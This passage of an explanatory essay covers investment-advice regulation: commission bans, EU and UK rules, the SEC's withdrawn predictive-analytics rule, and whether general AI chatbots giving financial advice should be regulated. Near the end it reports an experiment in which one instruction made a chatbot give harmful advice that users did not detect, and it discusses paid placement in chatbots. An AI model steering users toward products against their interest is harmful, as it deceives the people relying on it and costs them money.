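A stricter duty could raise returns by forcing brokers to recommend better products. It could also raise them by increasing the cost of doing business until the worst firms leave the market, though some customers might then be left without a broker. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence that the advice itself improved, which strengthens the case for a stricter duty because the gain doesn't depend on driving firms out.

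Both studies are about annuities, which are more complicated than most funds and pay higher commissions. There is less room to improve on a broker's choice of index fund. The results apply better to expensive products sold by brokers than to a platform where most customers already buy cheap funds.

### Banning the payments

EU law already bans some payments from fund companies to sellers. Independent advisers and portfolio managers may not keep these payments, with limited exceptions, according to a June 2024 statement from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024). Other sellers may accept them if they disclose them, and if the payments improve the service to the client and don't interfere with the duty to act in the client's interest. A bank that meets these conditions can therefore keep selling funds on commission as long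 as it doesn't call its advice independent.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the ban to sales without advice, as part of a package called the Retail Investment Strategy. That would have covered most do-it-yourself platforms, where clients choose their own funds. The member states took the ban out in June 2024. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025 that relied on other safeguards:

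- A new test would make firms show that the payments they accept are consistent with the client's best interests, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*.
- Firms would have to compare the total cost of a product with similar products and with supervisors' benchmarks. Those that failed the comparison should not go on sale, as CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, another law firm's summary, explains.
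- Social media influencers who promote investments would have to disclose their deals with the companies behind them, according to Renew Europe.

Lannoo (2026), in *The Savings and Investment Union has had a bad start*, criticised the deal for being too complex and for still allowing the payments under certain conditions. EFAMA, the European fund industry's association, complained in its press release *EU Member States endorse Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) that the text left existing barriers to investing in place.

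The member states endorsed the deal in June 2026, and nearly everyone expected the Parliament to follow, but it rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, as the German news agency dpa reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter sympathetic to the investor groups, blames fund industry lobbying, and EFAMA had asked members to reject the text. But most of the votes against came from the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats. The directive failed because some members thought it too weak and others found it too burdensome. René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in the Parliament, criticised the missing ban on commission and said that the new rules would have overloaded consumers with information. Markus Ferber, a German conservative, objected to adding new layers of regulation and wanted the Commission to start again.

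According to Mulder, the investors' group BETTER FINANCE thought even the weakened text was better than the current rules because it would at least have required cost comparisons. The Council must now decide what to do with the file and could negotiate changes. Until it does, the current rules remain, and bank customers in much of Europe will go on paying for advice through their funds.

Britain has gone further, banning commission for personal advice from the end of 2012 and for platforms in stages from 2014. After the platform ban, costs fell and best-buy lists became more informative, but platforms also favoured their own funds more strongly. A ban on payments between companies can't remove the profit that a company makes on its own fund. The EU's cost comparison might have dealt with this better, because an overpriced fund would have failed it whoever owned the fund.

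### Does strict regulation leave people without advice?

Opponents of commission bans and fiduciary rules argue that small savers will lose their advisers. A broker can earn a living from many small commissions, but few people with £5,000 will pay several hundred pounds for an hour's advice. Savers who stop investing as a result gain little from reduced conflicts of interest.

In 2017, the consulting firm Deloitte studied 21 financial firms for SIFMA, the American securities industry's association. It found that just over half had limited or ended commission-based advice on retirement accounts because of the Labor Department's rule. The changes affected about 10.2 million accounts holding $900 billion. Deloitte also estimated that larger firms' start-up costs for complying with the rule would exceed $4.7 billion.

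SIFMA opposed the rule, and many clients who lost commission-based advice could still get advice through an account with an annual fee, or choose their own funds. The average affected account held about $88,000, so the changes reached well beyond the smallest savers. Some clients did have reason to complain. Somebody who puts $50,000 into a fund with a 4% load pays $2,000 once, while a 1% annual fee would come to about $5,000 over ten years, even if the balance never grew. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a client who wants continuing help, but not for one who just wants to buy a fund.

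In Britain, the number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, as the ban on commission approached. The drop probably had several causes, because exam requirements became tougher at the same time and some large banks were giving up advice. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional regulated advice. That figure does not show how many would have received good advice under the commission system.

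The evidence from Canada is more worrying, because fewer households owned mutual funds after some provinces tightened their requirements for advisers. But those rules governed who could sell funds, not commission. In the Oregon pension plan, by contrast, most people who would have used a broker did better with a target-date fund. A government that restricts commission could therefore reduce the harm by making sure that people have a cheap default, which costs far less than individual advice. This is easiest in workplace pensions, where an employer can enrol people automatically, and hardest for money in a bank account.

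### Why platforms stick to impersonal lists

Most of the duties on advisers apply only to personal recommendations. In Britain, a firm that makes a recommendation based on an individual's circumstances needs authorisation to give advice and has to check that the recommendation suits them. A firm that only provides information, or narrows down the options, does not. Consider a British platform that knows one of its clients is 60 and holds nothing but technology funds:

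| What the platform shows this client | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| All its funds, sorted by one-year return | Information |
| The best-buy list that every client sees | General recommendation, with no check on the individual |
| "People near retirement who hold no bonds could consider this bond fund" | Targeted support, for which the firm needs permission |
| "You should move half your money into this bond fund" | Personal advice, with a full suitability check |

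A ranking costs a platform almost nothing, but personal advice requires staff or software to collect the client's details, keep records and deal with complaints if the advice was wrong. Suppose the advice costs £200 per client and the platform charges 0.35% a year on the client's money. It earns £35 a year on £10,000, so it would need nearly six years to recover the cost. The platform is free to show a technology fund at the top of the screen to a client who already holds several, but it takes on a legal risk if it tells that client to sell some of them.

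American rules draw a similar line. Under 2001 guidance from the brokers' own regulator, which the SEC drew on when it wrote Regulation Best Interest, a communication is more likely to be a recommendation the more closely the firm tailors it to a customer. Software that studies a customer's financial or online activity and then sends them particular investments to buy is making a recommendation, while a search tool that lets customers sort a wide range of funds by performance generally isn't. By that standard, many of the personalised promotions that Tencent and Ant Group tested in China would be recommendations if an American broker sent them.

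Britain's targeted support, which began in 2026, falls between general guidance and personalised advice. Authorised firms can make recommendations about pensions and investments that are designed for a group of people with common characteristics. This should let a platform warn a 60-year-old client about holding only technology funds, but it won't take account of everything about them, such as a large company pension that makes the risk acceptable. Personalised advice would be better for that client if it were honest and cheap, but an algorithm with detailed data about the client can also identify which expensive fund they are most likely to buy.

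### The SEC's attempt to regulate the formula

The SEC tried to deal with that danger directly. In July 2023 it proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics", which would have covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method that a broker or investment adviser uses to predict or guide investors' behaviour. That included personalised lists and the notifications that trading apps send. A firm would have had to do four things:

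1. Examine each tool it uses with investors for conflicts of interest, meaning any case where the tool takes the firm's own interests into account.
2. Decide whether the conflict puts the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.
3. If it does, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.
4. Keep written policies and records, and review them every year.

Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The cautious customer from the five-fund example shows what neutralising means. Her bond fund scored 2.36% on the robo-advisers' formula, and the platform's own mixed fund scored 0%. The platform earns $10 when she buys the first and $60 when she buys the second. Suppose it adds a bonus to each fund's score for every dollar it earns:

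| Bonus per dollar of income | Bond fund's score | Own-brand fund's score | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36% | 0% | Bond fund |
| 0.03 points | 2.66% | 1.80% | Bond fund |
| 0.05 points | 2.86% | 3.00% | Own-brand fund |

The platform could eliminate the conflict by removing the bonus. It could perhaps neutralise the conflict by keeping the bonus too small to change which fund she sees first, though it would have to check this for every customer. A bonus of 0.05 points puts the platform's income ahead of her interests, and she couldn't tell this from the list.

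The industry objected strongly, saying that the definition was so broad that it would cover ordinary spreadsheets and retirement calculators, and that counting any interest of the firm as a conflict would include harmless tools. A reminder to pay into a pension, for example, raises the firm's income and usually helps the customer. Firms also argued that Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty already covered recommendations, and that the proposal abandoned the American tradition of letting investors decide once they know the facts. The SEC argued that software can steer millions of people at once and that customers can't see how.

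The objection that the rule was too broad was a good reason to narrow it, for example to tools that choose or rank investments. The argument that existing duties were enough is weaker, since those duties mostly don't cover the impersonal rankings many investors rely on. And disclosure is least useful when the customer would need to understand a formula.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with others on subjects such as cybersecurity and the safekeeping of clients' assets, the law firm Ropes & Gray reported. According to the official notice, SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency will not issue a final version, and any future action would start with a new proposal. American firms that use software to recommend investments still have to meet the duties that apply to human brokers and advisers.

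### Why general chatbots fall outside the rules

In Britain, a company doesn't become a financial adviser just because its chatbot gives answers as personal as an adviser's. According to Mills, a firm needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries out a listed activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. A general-purpose chatbot can influence a decision about a fund without clearly meeting these conditions. The FCA considers general chatbots outside its remit, but thinks tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it.

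In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a lawyer at FS Legal Solicitors, tested the FCA's view by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and thinks the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". The difficulty for the FCA is that customers can use a chatbot as an adviser even if the company that makes it did not design it as one.

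Many young adults overestimate their protection when they use AI for financial information. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they would get compensation if the advice went wrong. Some 38% were happy to make an investment decision on the AI's output alone, but 73% knew that it can be wrong and 86% saw the need to check its sources.

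A larger survey gave a similar result. In a poll of 5,026 users of financial services that the FCA commissioned in April, only 40% recognised that someone who follows a general chatbot's advice about investment options has no formal route to redress (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026).

### Should the line move?

The FCA's board commissioned *The Mills Review*, and its author, Sheldon Mills, was an executive director of the regulator. The July 2026 review recommends that the FCA examine the effects of general chatbots within three to six months, and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are. One change under discussion would bring general chatbots under the rules, and a separate one would let regulated firms give more personal help.

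Supporters of the first change argue that anyone who influences people's investments the way an adviser does should have the same duties. Mills is particularly concerned that paid placement and referral deals could become established in chatbots before regulators adapt. The Bayreuth experiment supports that concern, because a single instruction turned helpful advice into harmful advice without users noticing. Users who lose money that way cannot complain to an ombudsman.

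The argument against requiring a licence for AI advice is that it could cut off help from people who have no alternative. Most British consumers don't pay for advice, and in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, ordinary people who followed ChatGPT's advice would have saved and invested more sensibly than most of them do. If AI companies had to check suitability and pay compensation, they might make their chatbots refuse to discuss investments. A narrower rule that banned only undisclosed payments for recommendations would address the conflict of interest without requiring every chatbot to be licensed as a financial adviser.

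Regulated firms mostly want the second change. They complain that they can't offer the personal help that an unregulated chatbot gives. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and advisers, calls for "a level playing field for regulated firms" in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Mills suggests that firms could eventually use AI for more individual recommendations if it becomes more capable and less prone to error. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, doubts that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would close the advice gap, and wants firms to be able to prove that their recommendations suit the client. A bank is more likely than the provider of a general chatbot to have its own funds to sell, so looser rules on personalisation would need stricter rules on conflicts.

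The FCA responded to the review in October. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said it was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, EconoTimes reported. She asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. The FCA also published examples of good practice for financial firms, which contain no new requirements. In the speech, which Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) covered, Rusu said the aim was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

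Disclaimers might correct the mistaken belief that chatbot users can claim compensation, but they are less likely to protect people from a bad recommendation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's instructions weakened its influence, but an AI label did not. The FCA could ask companies to disclose whether anyone pays for a recommendation. This would be more useful than another warning that AI makes mistakes, which most young investors already know.

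Three days after Rusu's speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Mills had recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for wider powers in the longer term, but he thinks it can clarify the boundary through guidance, without new legislation. The six months he allowed for the review of general chatbots end in early January 2027.
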